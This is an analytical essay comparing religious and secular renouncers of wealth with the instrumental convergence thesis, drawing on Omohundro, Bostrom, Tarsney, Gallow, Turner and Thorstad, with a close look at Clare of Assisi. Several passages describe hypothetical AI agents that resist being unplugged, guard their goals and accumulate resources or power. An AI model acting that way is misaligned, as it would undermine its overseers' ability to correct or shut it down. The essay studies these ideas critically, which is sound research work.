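# Ascetic goals that forbid wealth and power, and what they show about instrumental convergence

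## What instrumental convergence claims and what ascetics refuse

Asceticism is giving up comfort, property or family life for a religious or moral goal. Catholic monks and nuns vow poverty. Jain mendicants walk barefoot from town to town and beg for food, and the Buddhist monastic code forbids monks to accept money. Some people in rich countries choose, for nonreligious reasons, to earn and buy far less than they could. All of these people can be called "renouncers", meaning people who refuse wealth, power or both as part of a long-term goal.

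The instrumental convergence thesis, which comes from the study of artificial intelligence, is the claim that agents with most final goals have reason to seek the same few means. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and means are anything useful for reaching it, such as money, influence, knowledge or staying alive. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to own every Elvis record both do better if they are alive and have money. Ascetics pursue goals at least as demanding as these, often for fifty years, and turn money down. They look like exceptions to the thesis, but it isn't obvious whether they are, or to which part of it.

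### The thesis

The modern argument for instrumental convergence begins with Omohundro (2007), *The Basic AI Drives*, a short paper published in 2008. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, presented the paper at a conference and used the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. Nobody has given this robot a wish to survive, but it can't play chess if it is unplugged, so if it can see that far ahead, it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also has a reason to improve its own software, protect its goal from tampering, and acquire more space, time, matter and energy, because more of these helps with "almost all goals".

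The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its name. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, claimed that certain things would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. He listed five:

- Self-preservation. An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for it by still being around.
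- Keeping one's final goals unchanged, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent that comes to want something else will stop working for what it wants now.
- Better cognition. Cleverer and better-informed agents make better decisions.
- Better technology, meaning more efficient ways of turning what one has into what one wants.
- Resources, which with good enough technology an agent can convert into almost anything.

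Power is not on the list by name. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that later writers made it the centre of the discussion because they saw most of the listed items as ways of being able to do more.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that an agent sometimes resists through willpower, whereas his claim is about reasons. He remarks that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, though filing one serves many human goals. The distinction matters for ascetics because so much ascetic literature is about craving. A monk may have an excellent reason to get money without feeling any desire for it, or he may crave it when it would do nothing for his goal.

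Both authors also limit their claims to "almost all" goals or "a wide range" of goals. One exception does not refute a claim about most goals, and the literature already contains several. Omohundro himself described an agent that scores its future by how long its own stored scoring rule reads zero. Such an agent does best by rewriting the rule, so it has no reason to keep its goal intact. Bostrom allows in a note that even a superintelligence without rivals might leave some technology undeveloped because it has a final value that requires abstention. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* includes, under "Pathological Cases", an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Tarsney makes "most goals" precise by imagining an agent whose goals come from a random draw, and finds that such an agent is more likely than not, but not certain, to choose an option that strictly widens what it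 can bring about.

An agent that wants little is not necessarily an exception, though. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count again and again. If it has no competing goals and loses nothing by using the resources, it never has a reason to stop.

So renouncers cannot refute the thesis, but they can help show which goals it doesn't cover and how much of the space of possible goals those make up. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 5*, thought that share was rather small, since only "specifically tailored or unusual goals" would safely rule the drives out. Yet they also noted that many people avoid improving their own reasoning or reject high-powered careers, and counted this against the stronger form of Omohundro's claim. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges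 to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, also looked for weaknesses in the theory, including in "the messy case of human motivations".

A commenter under the Armstrong post made the good point that giving up a means in exchange for something one wants for its own sake is no counterexample to instrumental convergence, because that is what means are for. People who spend their savings on a trip to Tahiti have not shown that savings are useless. The same reasoning applies to the banker who retires early to go sailing, but not obviously to the monk, who buys nothing with the money he turns away.

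Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, helps show what a real exception would look like by splitting Bostrom's sentence into two claims. The first is that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents will pursue those means. The second does not follow from the first, because agents want several things at once. Thorstad writes that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

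An ascetic might challenge either the claim that wealth and power are useful or the claim that agents will seek them. A hermit whose whole goal is to own nothing is a counterexample to the first claim, because having money would mean failing at that goal. A nun who runs a hospital for the poor and refuses to have any money of her own looks the same from outside, but her refusal bears only on the second claim. Money would help her a good deal, but something else she values stops her from taking it.

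### What renouncers give up

The Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* sets out three "evangelical counsels", chastity, poverty and obedience, which members of Catholic religious orders profess by vows or similar bonds. Chastity means complete celibacy. Poverty means a life that is poor in fact and in spirit, with "a dependence and limitation in the use and disposition of goods". Obedience means submitting one's will to lawful superiors when they command within the order's constitutions. Those constitutions also set out how members live all three counsels. *The Evangelical Counsels*, by the Franziskanerinnen Thuine, a German community, describes the commitment more plainly. The sisters pledge to own nothing, to forgo marriage, and to embrace God's will as the Church proposes it and as they discern it with their superiors.

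The same code gives members two kinds of aim. They follow Christ more closely and strive for the perfection of charity, which are aims about their own lives. They also dedicate themselves to "the building up of the Church, and to the salvation of the world". Money and influence would clearly be useful for the second kind.

Jain monks and nuns take five great vows: not to harm any living thing, not to lie, not to take anything they haven't been given, to remain celibate, and to own nothing. Full monks in the Digambara branch carry the last vow, *aparigraha* (non-possession), as far as giving up clothes. Jains think of karma as a fine matter that clings to the soul and keeps it in the cycle of rebirth, and the vows are meant to stop more from gathering and to wear away what is there. Buddhist monks and nuns follow a long code that limits their personal belongings to a few items such as robes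 and an alms bowl, forbids them to accept gold and silver, and leaves them to depend on lay people for food. Their final goal is to end craving, and with it suffering.

People who choose simplicity in rich societies follow no formal code and answer to no superior. They cut their hours, take lower-paid jobs, move somewhere smaller, or buy second-hand. Their reasons vary (time with children, the environment, peace of mind), and they can return to their old way of life whenever they like. They normally keep what they own, and they continue to vote and hold positions of authority.

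"Refusing the means" is too coarse a description, because renouncers refuse only some of what is on Bostrom's list. They mainly refuse resources and, when they vow obedience, much of their power to decide. Most keep themselves alive as carefully as anyone else, though the Jain fast to death is a striking exception. Many traditions prize study. Renouncers also try harder than almost anyone to keep their goals unchanged, the second item on the list, and a lifelong vow is an attempt to do so.

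### Ownership, use and control

"She has no property" can mean that she lacks ownership, use or control. Ownership is legal title to a thing, use is an activity such as consuming, occupying or driving it, and control is deciding what happens to it. Each can belong to a different person. For example, a grandmother may have the title to a car she no longer drives, while her grandson takes it to work every day and her daughter keeps the keys, decides who may have it at the weekend, and will decide when to sell it.

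Church law also separates owning goods from managing and using them. Under canon 668, a person about to make first vows chooses who will manage her goods and who will use them. She makes a will, at least before her final vows, so she may well still legally own a house. Whatever she earns by her work as a member belongs to the order. Some orders go further and, under the last part of the same canon, require members to renounce their goods altogether.

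A religious order can be rich even when its members own nothing. Canon 634 allows religious institutes to acquire, possess, administer and dispose of property, but requires them to avoid any appearance of excess or "immoderate wealth". The property belongs to the community, and an abbot with no personal bank account may direct the use of a large estate.

Of the three, legal title matters least to the thesis. An agent needs to be able to direct resources toward its goal, and owning them matters only insofar as it secures that control. A renouncer who gives up ownership but keeps control has given up little of what Bostrom described.

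### Constraint and record aim

A vow can also be either a constraint, which is a rule on the present act, or a record aim, which is the aim of having as few breaches as possible over a whole life. Suppose a man has resolved not to lie. His employer is about to move him to a sales desk, where he expects to lie about once a week. He could avoid the transfer with one lie today about a bad back. If his resolution is a constraint, he tells the truth and goes to the sales desk, where the same rule will apply each week. If it is a record aim, he lies about his back to avoid the later lies.

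A monk under a constraint against accepting coins hands back the coin he is offered, and the constraint gives him no reason to plan for tomorrow. Under a record aim, he has reason to live where nobody presses coins on him, maintain his resolve, and perhaps take an interest in who becomes the next abbot. He might even accept this one coin if it would pay for a door that keeps out the next hundred. Unlike a constraint, a record aim is a goal that extends into the future, which is the condition from which Bostrom derives the reasons for staying alive and guarding one's goals. Constraints of this kind also appear in the AI literature. The LessWrong Wiki quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one can always have an agent with a final preference not to do some particular thing.

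Real vows are seldom so clearly either constraints or goals. The Vatican code requires members to observe the counsels "faithfully and fully", which sounds like a constraint. The same sentence also requires them to strive for the perfection of their state, which sounds like something they could do better or worse at over a lifetime.

### Four views

Four accounts of renouncers are in play.

- Their goals are real exceptions: for a person whose aim is to hold little and act in a certain way, wealth and power are no help, because having them is failing.
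- The need for power returns inside the goal: keeping a vow for a lifetime takes safety, shelter and protection from interference, so renouncers end up needing means after all.
- Vows hold back a desire that remains: renouncers want money and standing as other people do, and the vow is a precommitment, a way of removing or penalising one's own later options so as not to choose them.
- Self-denial buys influence: refusing wealth is a costly signal, an act that shows a hidden quality because people without the quality would find it too expensive, and others repay it with trust, gifts and authority.

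More than one of these explanations can be true, even of the same monk, but they predict different things. If the goals are real exceptions, renouncers should sometimes let their way of life fail when the only way to save it is to take money or office. If the need for power returns, renouncers under threat should go to court, look for patrons and buy the land. If the vow only holds back a desire for wealth and power, that desire should show when an order relaxes its rule or a monk leaves, and renunciation should be rare among people who have taken no vow. If self-denial is a way of earning influence, it should weaken where nobody is watching, and the most austere renouncers should receive the most gifts. Who controls the property that members have given up bears on all four explanations, as does whether anyone will keep to such a goal when it means dying.

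The sincerity of renouncers will not settle much. Bostrom lists signalling among the reasons an agent might change its own final goals, because others will deal with it more readily if they can see that it truly wants to keep its word. Similarly, a monk could have come to want poverty for its own sake, no longer thinking of any advantage, and still owe his influence to it.

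## The view that goals about one's own holdings and conduct are exceptions

Someone who wants to walk to Santiago de Compostela has no use for a train ticket. The train would get her to the same cathedral weeks sooner, but her goal includes the way she gets there. She isn't making a sacrifice by refusing the train, and she hasn't weighed speed against something she values more.

On the view that ascetic goals are real exceptions to instrumental convergence, a hermit who wants to own nothing has no use for money, because having it would defeat the goal. Likewise, an agent whose goal is to live under somebody else's orders has no use for high office. This holds however intelligent the agent is and however easily it could get the money or the office, since greater intelligence would only make it better at avoiding them.

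A goal that forbids wealth or power can be about holdings or about conduct. A man who wants to own as little as possible can take a stranger's purse if he then gives it away, but a man who wants never to accept money can't take it even to pass it on. Either goal is an exception to instrumental convergence only for the things it rules out. A man who only wants to hold no legal title can still control as much as he likes, and neither kind of goal gives him a reason to avoid learning or staying alive.

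Defenders of instrumental convergence can accept all this, because they only made claims about most goals. They would dispute how much it matters. Goals like the hermit's might be rare exceptions among goals that otherwise favour money and power. Or, once goals can be about conduct, it might no longer be true that most goals favour money and power. We can't decide between these possibilities without defining "most".

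### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree that branches at each of the agent's choices and at each chance event. Every path ends in a final outcome. A strategy is a plan for every choice the agent might face. It determines the probability of each outcome, though usually not which outcome occurs. Tarsney calls the list of outcome probabilities a lottery. At any point in the tree, the lotteries open to the agent are those it could get by following some strategy. The agent may also toss a coin to choose between strategies, which gives it mixtures of those lotteries.

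A utility function describes the agent's final goals by giving each outcome a number between 0 and 1. The agent picks the strategy with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. Tarsney draws the numbers at random to represent the uncertainty of an observer who has no idea what the agent wants. The draw treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the numbers of two outcomes gives an equally likely result. Every range of utilities is possible, but the draw almost never gives all outcomes the same number, because an agent with that utility function would have no goals.

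The simplest of Tarsney's definitions of power compares sets of lotteries. Being rich gives an agent more power than being poor if the rich agent can get every lottery that the poor agent can get, and some others. Tarsney's first proposition is that an agent with a randomly drawn utility function is then more likely than not, though not certain, to choose being rich. No agent does worse by being rich, because the best lottery open to the poor agent is also open to the rich one. For any lottery that only the rich agent can get, some utility functions rate it above everything open to the poor agent, and they still do if their numbers change slightly, so the probability of drawing one of them is above zero. Agents with those utility functions choose to be rich, and the rest are indifferent and choose either option with equal probability.

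The second proposition needs a stricter definition, on which the rich agent can get any lottery the poor agent could get, and also any slightly different lottery made by moving a little probability from one outcome to another. An agent that prefers some outcomes to others can then always improve on the poor agent's lottery by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, so it chooses wealth with probability 1. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money may work roughly like this, but admits that the claim involves a good deal of idealisation and that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

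Whether a rich person can get everything a poor person can depends on what counts as part of an outcome. If an outcome includes how much the person owns along the way, then staying poor is an outcome open only to the poor person.

### The purse

Suppose a stranger offers a woman a purse with enough money to help one of two neighbours, Anna or Ben. If she accepts, she can help Anna, help Ben, or put the purse in a drawer and help nobody. If she refuses, she helps nobody.

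If only the results count, there are three possible outcomes. Accepting gives her a choice of all three, and refusing gives her one of the same three, so this is a case for Tarsney's first proposition. Draw her ranking of the outcomes at random and leave ties between them aside. Two times in three she most wants to help Anna or to help Ben, and she takes the purse. One time in three she most wants nobody to get help, and then she doesn't mind whether she takes it and tosses a coin. She accepts five times in six overall, and when she refuses it is only because the coin came down that way. (The second proposition would apply if the stranger answered a refusal by drawing lots between the three results. Then she would accept for certain, since she could simply pick the result she liked best.)

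If the outcomes also record whether the woman took the purse, there are four: she takes it and helps Anna, takes it and helps Ben, takes it and helps nobody, or refuses it and helps nobody. Accepting rules out the last, so it no longer offers everything that refusing does, and the first proposition doesn't apply. If she ranks refusing highest, as an ascetic would, she refuses and is not making a mistake.

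In *Instrumental Divergence*, which tests Bostrom's thesis with decision theory, Gallow calls the two ways of describing the choice "small world" and "grand world" decisions. In a small world decision, different acts can lead to the same outcome. In a grand world decision, the outcomes include which act the agent chose, so different acts always lead to different outcomes. Gallow thinks real agents face grand world decisions, and proves that for any act available in such a decision, infinitely many possible sets of desires make that act better than all the others. An ascetic ranking is therefore always possible in a grand world decision, whatever the purse contains.

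Refusing is still only one of the four outcomes, though, so a random ranking puts it first one time in four, and the woman accepts the other three times. Tarsney's definition of power fits this version too. If we swap the labels "takes it and helps nobody" and "refuses it and helps nobody", the one outcome of refusing becomes one of the three outcomes of accepting. Whenever such a swap is possible, an agent with a random ranking is at least as likely to choose the option with more outcomes.

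Gallow's results explain the three-in-four figure. A random agent is as likely to prefer refusing over helping Anna as the reverse, and the same holds for any two individual plans. The bias arises because three of the four plans involve accepting, so the best plan is more likely to be one of those. Gallow finds the same bias in an agent that can either keep its present desires and choose between two prizes later, or change its desires so that it will take the first prize. Keeping them leaves two possible outcomes and changing them leaves one, so the agent will more often keep them.

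This is a bias towards having more choices later, which need not mean having more money or living longer. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to choose the roulette, because more plans begin that way. Gallow also shows that if the desires are drawn from a bell curve, agents lean towards acts that leave less to chance. So if the woman can't tell what the money would do once she spent it, while refusing leads to one sure result, the probability that she accepts falls from three in four towards one in two.

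Tarsney considers agents with preferences about their own acts only in closing, and grants that such preferences would undo the second proposition. No one can be certain that an agent will take the purse if it might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to taking purses. But Tarsney expects the weaker claims to hold, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it. The purse example supports this, since for every random ranking that puts refusing the purse first, there is another, like a miser's, that puts taking it and shutting it in a drawer first.

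### When every act counts

If the woman refuses the purse, she can still walk to Anna's door, walk to Ben's, or stay at home, though she will have nothing to give. Suppose that her ranking covers everything she does from now on, whether or not it has any effect. Three courses of action then follow accepting and three follow refusing, which makes six outcomes. A random ranking is as likely to have its favourite on one side as on the other, so random rankings no longer tend to favour accepting the purse.

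The best-known theorem about power-seeking depends on the same kind of counting. Alexander Turner and colleagues published it in 2021, and Thorstad examines it at length. The theorem applies to any assignment of rewards to the states of a small world. When those rewards are rearranged among the states, the agent does better to go where more options remain in at least half of the rearrangements that make a difference. An agent cannot leave the switched-off state, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it.

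Counting whole histories in this way gives opposite answers depending on whether the histories include the agent's acts. For example, suppose a program sees a black-and-white image of four pixels and flips one pixel each turn. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", meaning that nothing it does afterwards changes the image. If it flips pixel 2 first, it stays alive for two more turns and can produce 4 × 4 = 16 different series of images, compared with only one if it dies. If the program cares about the series of images it sees and ranks them randomly, it has a 16 in 17 chance of preferring pixel 2 to pixel 1. The bias grows very quickly with the number of pixels and turns. With a million pixels and 49 further turns, the program can produce 10^294 series if it stays alive and still only one if it dies.

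Now suppose the program's goal covers what it does as well as what it sees. After its death it can still choose pixel 3 and then pixel 1, or pixel 4 twice, though these choices have no effect. So 16 different histories follow death and 16 follow survival. If we pair each history that follows survival with one that follows death, swapping the values within every pair turns any ranking that favours survival into one that favours death, and vice versa, so there are equally many of each. A program with a random goal of this kind therefore has no general tendency to stay alive, or to do anything else in particular.

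If the program's goal depends only on the final image, the effect is weaker than for a series of images but doesn't disappear. Four pixels can make at most 16 images however long the program runs, so running longer doesn't keep increasing the advantage of staying on.

The even odds depend on something continuing to count the program's choices after its death. Counting choices after a loss is much more natural for money than for survival, because people without money still act, while a dead monk doesn't do anything, effective or not. Goals about conduct can therefore remove the pull towards wealth more easily than the pull towards staying alive.

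### Random rankings and goals that people hold

Nearly all of these rankings follow no pattern. One might put first a week in which the woman knocks twice at Ben's door on Monday, walks backwards on Tuesday and never opens a window. A program that pursued such a goal would seem to act at random. No monk lives like that, and no machine built for a purpose would either. Goals that people would write down depend on a few features of the world, such as who gets help, how many dots a video-game character eats or which team wins. If we count only goals like those, the purse example returns to its first version, in which five random agents in six accept.

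This objection is right that we can infer little about realistic goals from the even odds, but it doesn't follow that realistic goals favour accepting the purse. The obvious way to make the objection precise is to give simpler goals more weight, say by halving a goal's weight for each extra binary digit needed to describe it. For every goal that favours refusing, we can then try to produce a large number N of goals that favour accepting, by exchanging the values of outcomes in N different ways. But specifying which exchange to make takes about log₂ N digits, so each of the N goals has at most about 1/N of the original's weight, and together they weigh no more than the original. This argument therefore can't show that goals that favour accepting have most of the weight, though another argument might.

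Goals about conduct can also be very short. "Do this now" is equally short for any act, and "never accept a coin" is about as simple as "help Anna". But such goals still seem to be a small share of the goals anyone would choose to give an agent. If a notebook in a corner of the world contained a record of everything an agent did, most people's goals for that agent would not change, because most people don't care what is in the notebook. So the view allows for simple, coherent exceptions but doesn't show that they are common.

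Not all features favour acquisition, either. Imagine a program that plays a strategy game and gets a score at the end for the ore, timber and gas in its stores, with a fixed weight for each. If any weight is positive, the program gathers that resource and has to survive long enough to do so. If all three are negative, it throws everything away and gathers nothing more, and losing the game then makes no difference to its score. It resembles a monk who would let his monastery close rather than take the money that could save it. If a coin toss sets the sign of each weight, all three are negative one time in eight. A program with negative weights for ore and timber and a positive weight for gas is more like the usual renouncer, who gives up money and marriage but collects learning.

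Another objection is that exceptions are too easy to find if goals can be about conduct. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to exactly what the agent did and 0 to everything else. By that standard, a rock has the goal of lying still. If the ascetic's goal were of this kind, it would describe his behaviour without explaining it. But his rule against accepting money existed before anyone offered him any, and it applies to things he has never been offered before, such as cheques, gold teeth and gifts of land. Others can also catch him breaking the rule, which would be impossible if it were a function written afterwards to fit whatever he did.

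Thorstad raises a doubt about the counting itself that affects both sides. He takes a small world from Turner's paper in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or a permanent shutdown state, and in which most rearrangements of the rewards favour the rooms. He then replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With enough states in Dreamland, the theorem implies that most rearrangements favour going in. If we accept that conclusion, we could easily remove the danger from power-seeking machines by telling them about Dreamland. If we instead say that a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, then the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent would do, and the original result about shutdown loses its force as well.

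One can do the same to the purse example. If the outcome of refusing also records which of the 150 psalms the woman recites on her way home, refusing leads to 150 outcomes and accepting to three, so the top outcome in a random ranking follows refusal 150 times in 153. If the psalm is also recorded when she accepts, accepting leads to 450 outcomes and refusing to 150, and the chance that the top outcome follows acceptance returns to three in four. These additions change the odds without changing anyone's reasons for accepting or refusing a purse.

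Thorstad also doubts that what an agent would do with rearranged values tells us much about the agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a robber, but that doesn't show that he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. A nun could say the same about poverty. Her values came from her upbringing, her years as a novice and the women she lives with, not from a random draw, and one would need to know about those influences to predict whether she will take the purse. Tarsney uses the random agent to represent an observer's ignorance, and doesn't claim or argue that real agents get their goals in anything like that way.

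The argument therefore gives good support to the claim that a goal can concern an agent's own holdings and conduct, and so be an exception to instrumental convergence. It does not firmly establish how many goals are exceptions, because every figure so far (five in six, three in four, one in two) depended on a choice about which details to include in the description of an outcome.

### Agents that embody a trait

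Some goals about conduct concern character more than rules. In 2025 AI safety researchers discussed an agent that tries to embody certain traits rather than bring about certain outcomes. A monastery's guest master shows how such an agent could still plan. He works out rooms, meals and train times as carefully as any hotelier and judges his plans by their results, but he does this to be hospitable, and hospitality doesn't give him a reason to buy a neighboring hotel. The agent would likewise reason about outcomes within a task but choose its tasks according to the traits it tries to embody.

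The idea is attractive because a goal about one's own conduct seems less dangerous when it is slightly wrong. Suppose people try to build a machine that maximises human happiness and end up with one that maximises something slightly different. Its best strategy may still be to get control of everything first, since control helps with the wrong goal as much as with the right one. Now suppose they try to build a loyal friend and end up with one whose version of loyalty is slightly off. It might be tactless, or take the wrong person's side in a quarrel, but it is hard to see why a small error in the trait should make world domination the best way to act on it.

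A parish clerk who records the number of baptisms in a register shows the difference on a smaller scale. If he wants above all to minimize the gap between the register and the facts, he can either record the baptisms accurately or interfere with them so that they match the register. A clerk who is simply truthful writes down what happened and has no interest in making the world easier to record. A goal about outcomes can sometimes produce the same behaviour, but it has to be specified carefully to rule out every way of changing the facts to suit the register.

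Critics replied that this only moves the difficulty to the part of the agent that plans, which still seeks outcomes. If the task is hard or open-ended enough, the best plan may involve acquiring a great deal of power. Somebody has to keep the planner within the task, and anyone who knew how to do that could use the same method to control an ordinary outcome-seeking machine. Another critic doubted that traits can guide an agent without a list of what to do in each situation, which would have to grow with every new situation. However, defenders of virtue ethics have always counted practical wisdom among the virtues, which includes foreseeing what one's acts will lead to.

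People also manage without such a list. Novices learn hospitality mostly by watching others practise it, and they go on to cope with guests no list would have covered. The worry about the planner is harder to answer, and it depends on what the trait requires. A guest master who has to be hospitable to whoever is at the door tonight has only a small, finite task to plan. If he wants to be as hospitable as possible over his whole life, there is no natural end to what he could plan, and he may start to consider acquiring that hotel.

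The difference between a constraint and a record aim affects what sort of power an agent will want. In one of Tarsney's examples, applied to four possible outcomes, an agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome to a probability of one half, leaving the other three at one sixth each. An agent that thinks one outcome worthless and the rest perfect gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the bad one, and only 5/6 by raising a good one. An agent that values only one outcome gets 1/3 by ruling out one of the others and 1/2 by raising its favourite. A nun who would be content with almost any life in which she never breaks her vow is like the first agent. She has little use for the power to make things happen, but a good deal for the power to prevent one thing from happening to her.

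## The view that ascetic goals bring back the need for power

A nun whose only goal is to keep her vow may still need power, because other people can interfere. A bishop might order her convent to accept an estate, or a war might drive the sisters into a town where they can't eat without handling money. To protect herself against this, she would want influential friends and a good lawyer, even though her goal forbids her money and influence.

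### Thirty years under a vow

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that somebody forces a monk to break his vow, independently of other years. He then keeps his vow for 30 years with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55. If influence with the right people cuts the yearly chance to 0.5%, that probability rises to 0.995³⁰, or about 0.86. A founder who wants her convent to keep its vow for a century has even more to gain from such influence, because at the same yearly risks it raises the probability from about 0.13 to 0.61.

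The risk figures are invented, but a monk with a record aim benefits from any reduction in risk that he can get without a breach. Suppose instead that he must accept one forbidden gift to gain the influence. He can expect 0.6 forced breaches over the 30 years without the influence (30 × 0.02) and 0.15 with it, so he would commit one breach to avoid an expected 0.45. He should refuse, even if he cares only about the count. An abbess who counts the breaches of 40 sisters should accept, because her one breach would prevent an expected 18 of theirs (40 × 0.45). A record aim therefore gives more reason to seek power when it covers more people or more years.

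A constraint against accepting property doesn't give an ascetic this reason to seek power, and it is also hard to force someone to breach. A soldier who ties a purse to a monk's belt hasn't made the monk accept it, though the soldier could make refusing so painful that the monk gives in. Outsiders can more easily defeat a goal of owning nothing, because a court or a pope can make a woman an owner without her doing anything.

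Historical texts can partly settle whether real ascetics hold constraints or record aims. Clare of Assisi led a community of women at San Damiano who followed Francis of Assisi in owning nothing. In her *Testament*, she wrote that she had always taken care to observe poverty and to have the other sisters observe it. She wanted her successors to be bound to it too, and "for even greater security" she had asked popes to strengthen the commitment with privileges. Some historians doubt that she wrote the *Testament*, but her rule of 1253 serves the same purpose. In the translation on the website Sacred Texts, she hopes that "we and also those who might come after us" will never fall away from poverty. This goes beyond a record aim over one life, because it also counts breaches by women who were not yet born.

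Francis of Assisi had encouraged her in this. In his last message to the sisters, he told them to guard against anyone's advice to give up their poverty. He was prepared to use force with his own friars. In his testament, he ordered them to guard certain offenders among them "day and night", like men in chains, until a cardinal took charge of the offenders.

All of this evidence comes from founders, whose job was to make rules for other people. An ordinary sister at San Damiano may simply have refused whatever she was offered. We would learn little about her from the surviving documents, because someone who treats poverty only as a constraint on her own conduct has no reason to write to a pope about it.

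### Having to win in order to lose

In a variant of chess called suicide chess, a player wins by forcing the opponent to checkmate her. The opponent wants to be checkmated too, so he won't deliver mate while he has any other legal move. She therefore has to build a dominant position before she can force him to, and for about the first half the game looks much like ordinary chess.

Someone who wants to end up with little might be in the same position. If other people are determined to give her more, she first needs enough power to stop them.

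In a related experiment with ordinary chess, programmers replaced a program's judgement of each position with a random number and made it play against itself. The version that searched further ahead kept winning. It tended to choose moves that left it with more legal moves later, because a branch that leads to more positions is more likely to contain one with an extreme number. A version that looks only one move ahead in effect moves at random. The preference for having more options therefore depends on looking ahead, which a monk doesn't need to do if he merely hands back the coin in front of him.

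Ordinary property also differs from suicide chess in that people can give it up without anyone else's cooperation. Singh (2022), in *A Prince, a Pauper, Power, Panama*, points out that the prince in the story can put on rags without anyone's permission, whereas the pauper can live as a prince only because the prince allows it. A rich man can always leave everything behind and go to live in the woods. Singh takes this as a reason to want power whatever one's goals are, since the powerful keep the option of becoming poor. But if a person can become poor on her own, she doesn't have to dominate anybody first, and Singh's advice is useless to someone whose goal is never to accept wealth.

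The reply works for people who don't need anyone else's permission. A banker can give away his savings even if his children are furious. The reply works less well for someone who has promised to obey a superior who thinks she should have an income. Even if she gives away everything she owns, she may not be able to stay poor, because her superior can order her to accept an income.

### Work for other people

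Most renouncers also preach, nurse the sick or feed the poor. Even if they didn't need to protect their vow of poverty, this work could give them reasons to seek money and influence.

Critics of the trait-guided agents that AI safety researchers discussed in 2025 made a similar argument. One said that power helps an agent behave virtuously whatever the virtue is. For example, an agent whose virtue is to be an equal partner with other beings could gain a great deal of power and enforce equality on everyone. But someone who enforces equality on everyone isn't their equal. The plan makes sense for an agent that tries to maximise equality in the world, but an agent that treats whoever it is dealing with as an equal has no reason to follow it.

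The critics then asked how an agent could take virtuous actions without optimising for taking them. A defender replied that two kinds of agent are possible. One works hard now so that it can embody the virtue more fully in future, while the other embodies it now and accepts that it will be less able to later. They differ as a record aim differs from a constraint, except that they act on a trait instead of a rule. Nobody in the discussion showed which kind of agent training would produce.

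How much power would help also depends on the task, as with the monastery's guest master, and sometimes power wouldn't help at all. An airline passenger who would rather land somewhere else doesn't seize the controls if he can't fly. A brilliant child who cares only about how much candy it eats in the next ten minutes won't try to take over the world's candy factories, because there isn't time. An agent that stops at "good enough" won't seek power just to make success slightly more likely, though a very hard task may still require power.

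A religious sister who intends to end hunger in her city has a very hard task, and an endowment, a staff and the king's goodwill would help her. The Vatican's code sets even larger aims for religious orders.

Still, the fact that money would help doesn't mean the sister will take the endowment, just as it doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank. She can leave the work undone, do a smaller part of it, or find someone without a vow of poverty to own the hospital. How renouncers act when their work and their poverty conflict is better evidence of what she would do.

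### Clare of Assisi and Agnes of Prague

Clare's main opponent was Pope Gregory IX, who admired her and had supervised the new women's communities as a cardinal. He disliked the idea of destitute nuns who begged or waited for friars to feed them, and he feared the papacy would end up supporting them.

Pope Gregory IX came to Assisi in July 1228 to declare Francis a saint, and he probably met Clare then. *Chiara d'Assisi e il diritto di non avere diritti* (Bartoli, 2017) quotes the account in Thomas of Celano's life of Clare. Gregory offered her some possessions as protection against the dangers of the times, and she refused. He offered to release her from her vow if that was what worried her. She answered that she had no wish to be released from following Christ.

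If Clare had wanted only to keep her vows, she would have had no reason to refuse property once the pope had released her. Her answer fits someone who wanted poverty itself and used the vow to preserve it, which supports the view that such goals are real exceptions. This goal also explains why she needed protection, because a change in the rules could have defeated it without breaking her vow.

Clare got that protection on 17 September 1228, when a letter from Gregory IX confirmed the sisters' "proposal of highest poverty" and granted that nobody could compel them to receive possessions. Bartoli calls this document, the Privilege of Poverty, unique in papal law. Clare had asked for the right to live without the rights and exemptions that religious communities normally sought from popes.

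The only power the privilege gave the sisters was the power to refuse. It brought them no land, income or authority over anyone else. They could turn away an estate even if a bishop ordered them to take it, and anyone who overrode them risked the anger of God, in the usual closing words of such letters.

Clare may have asked for the privilege much earlier. Thomas of Celano relates that Innocent III, who died in 1216, was delighted by her strange request and wrote the first draft in his own hand. A French edition printed the supposed text in 1985. Ten years later Werner Maleczek, a specialist in thirteenth-century papal documents, argued that the text was a forgery, because many of its expressions did not match the usage of the papal chancery. He rejected Clare's *Testament* too. Kuster (1996) reviewed the question at length in *Das Armutsprivileg Innozenz' III. und Klaras Testament*. Bartoli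 once treated the privilege as genuine but now finds Maleczek's case against it convincing, though he doesn't think the *Testament* must be rejected as well. He suggests that Innocent wrote an informal note with no legal force.

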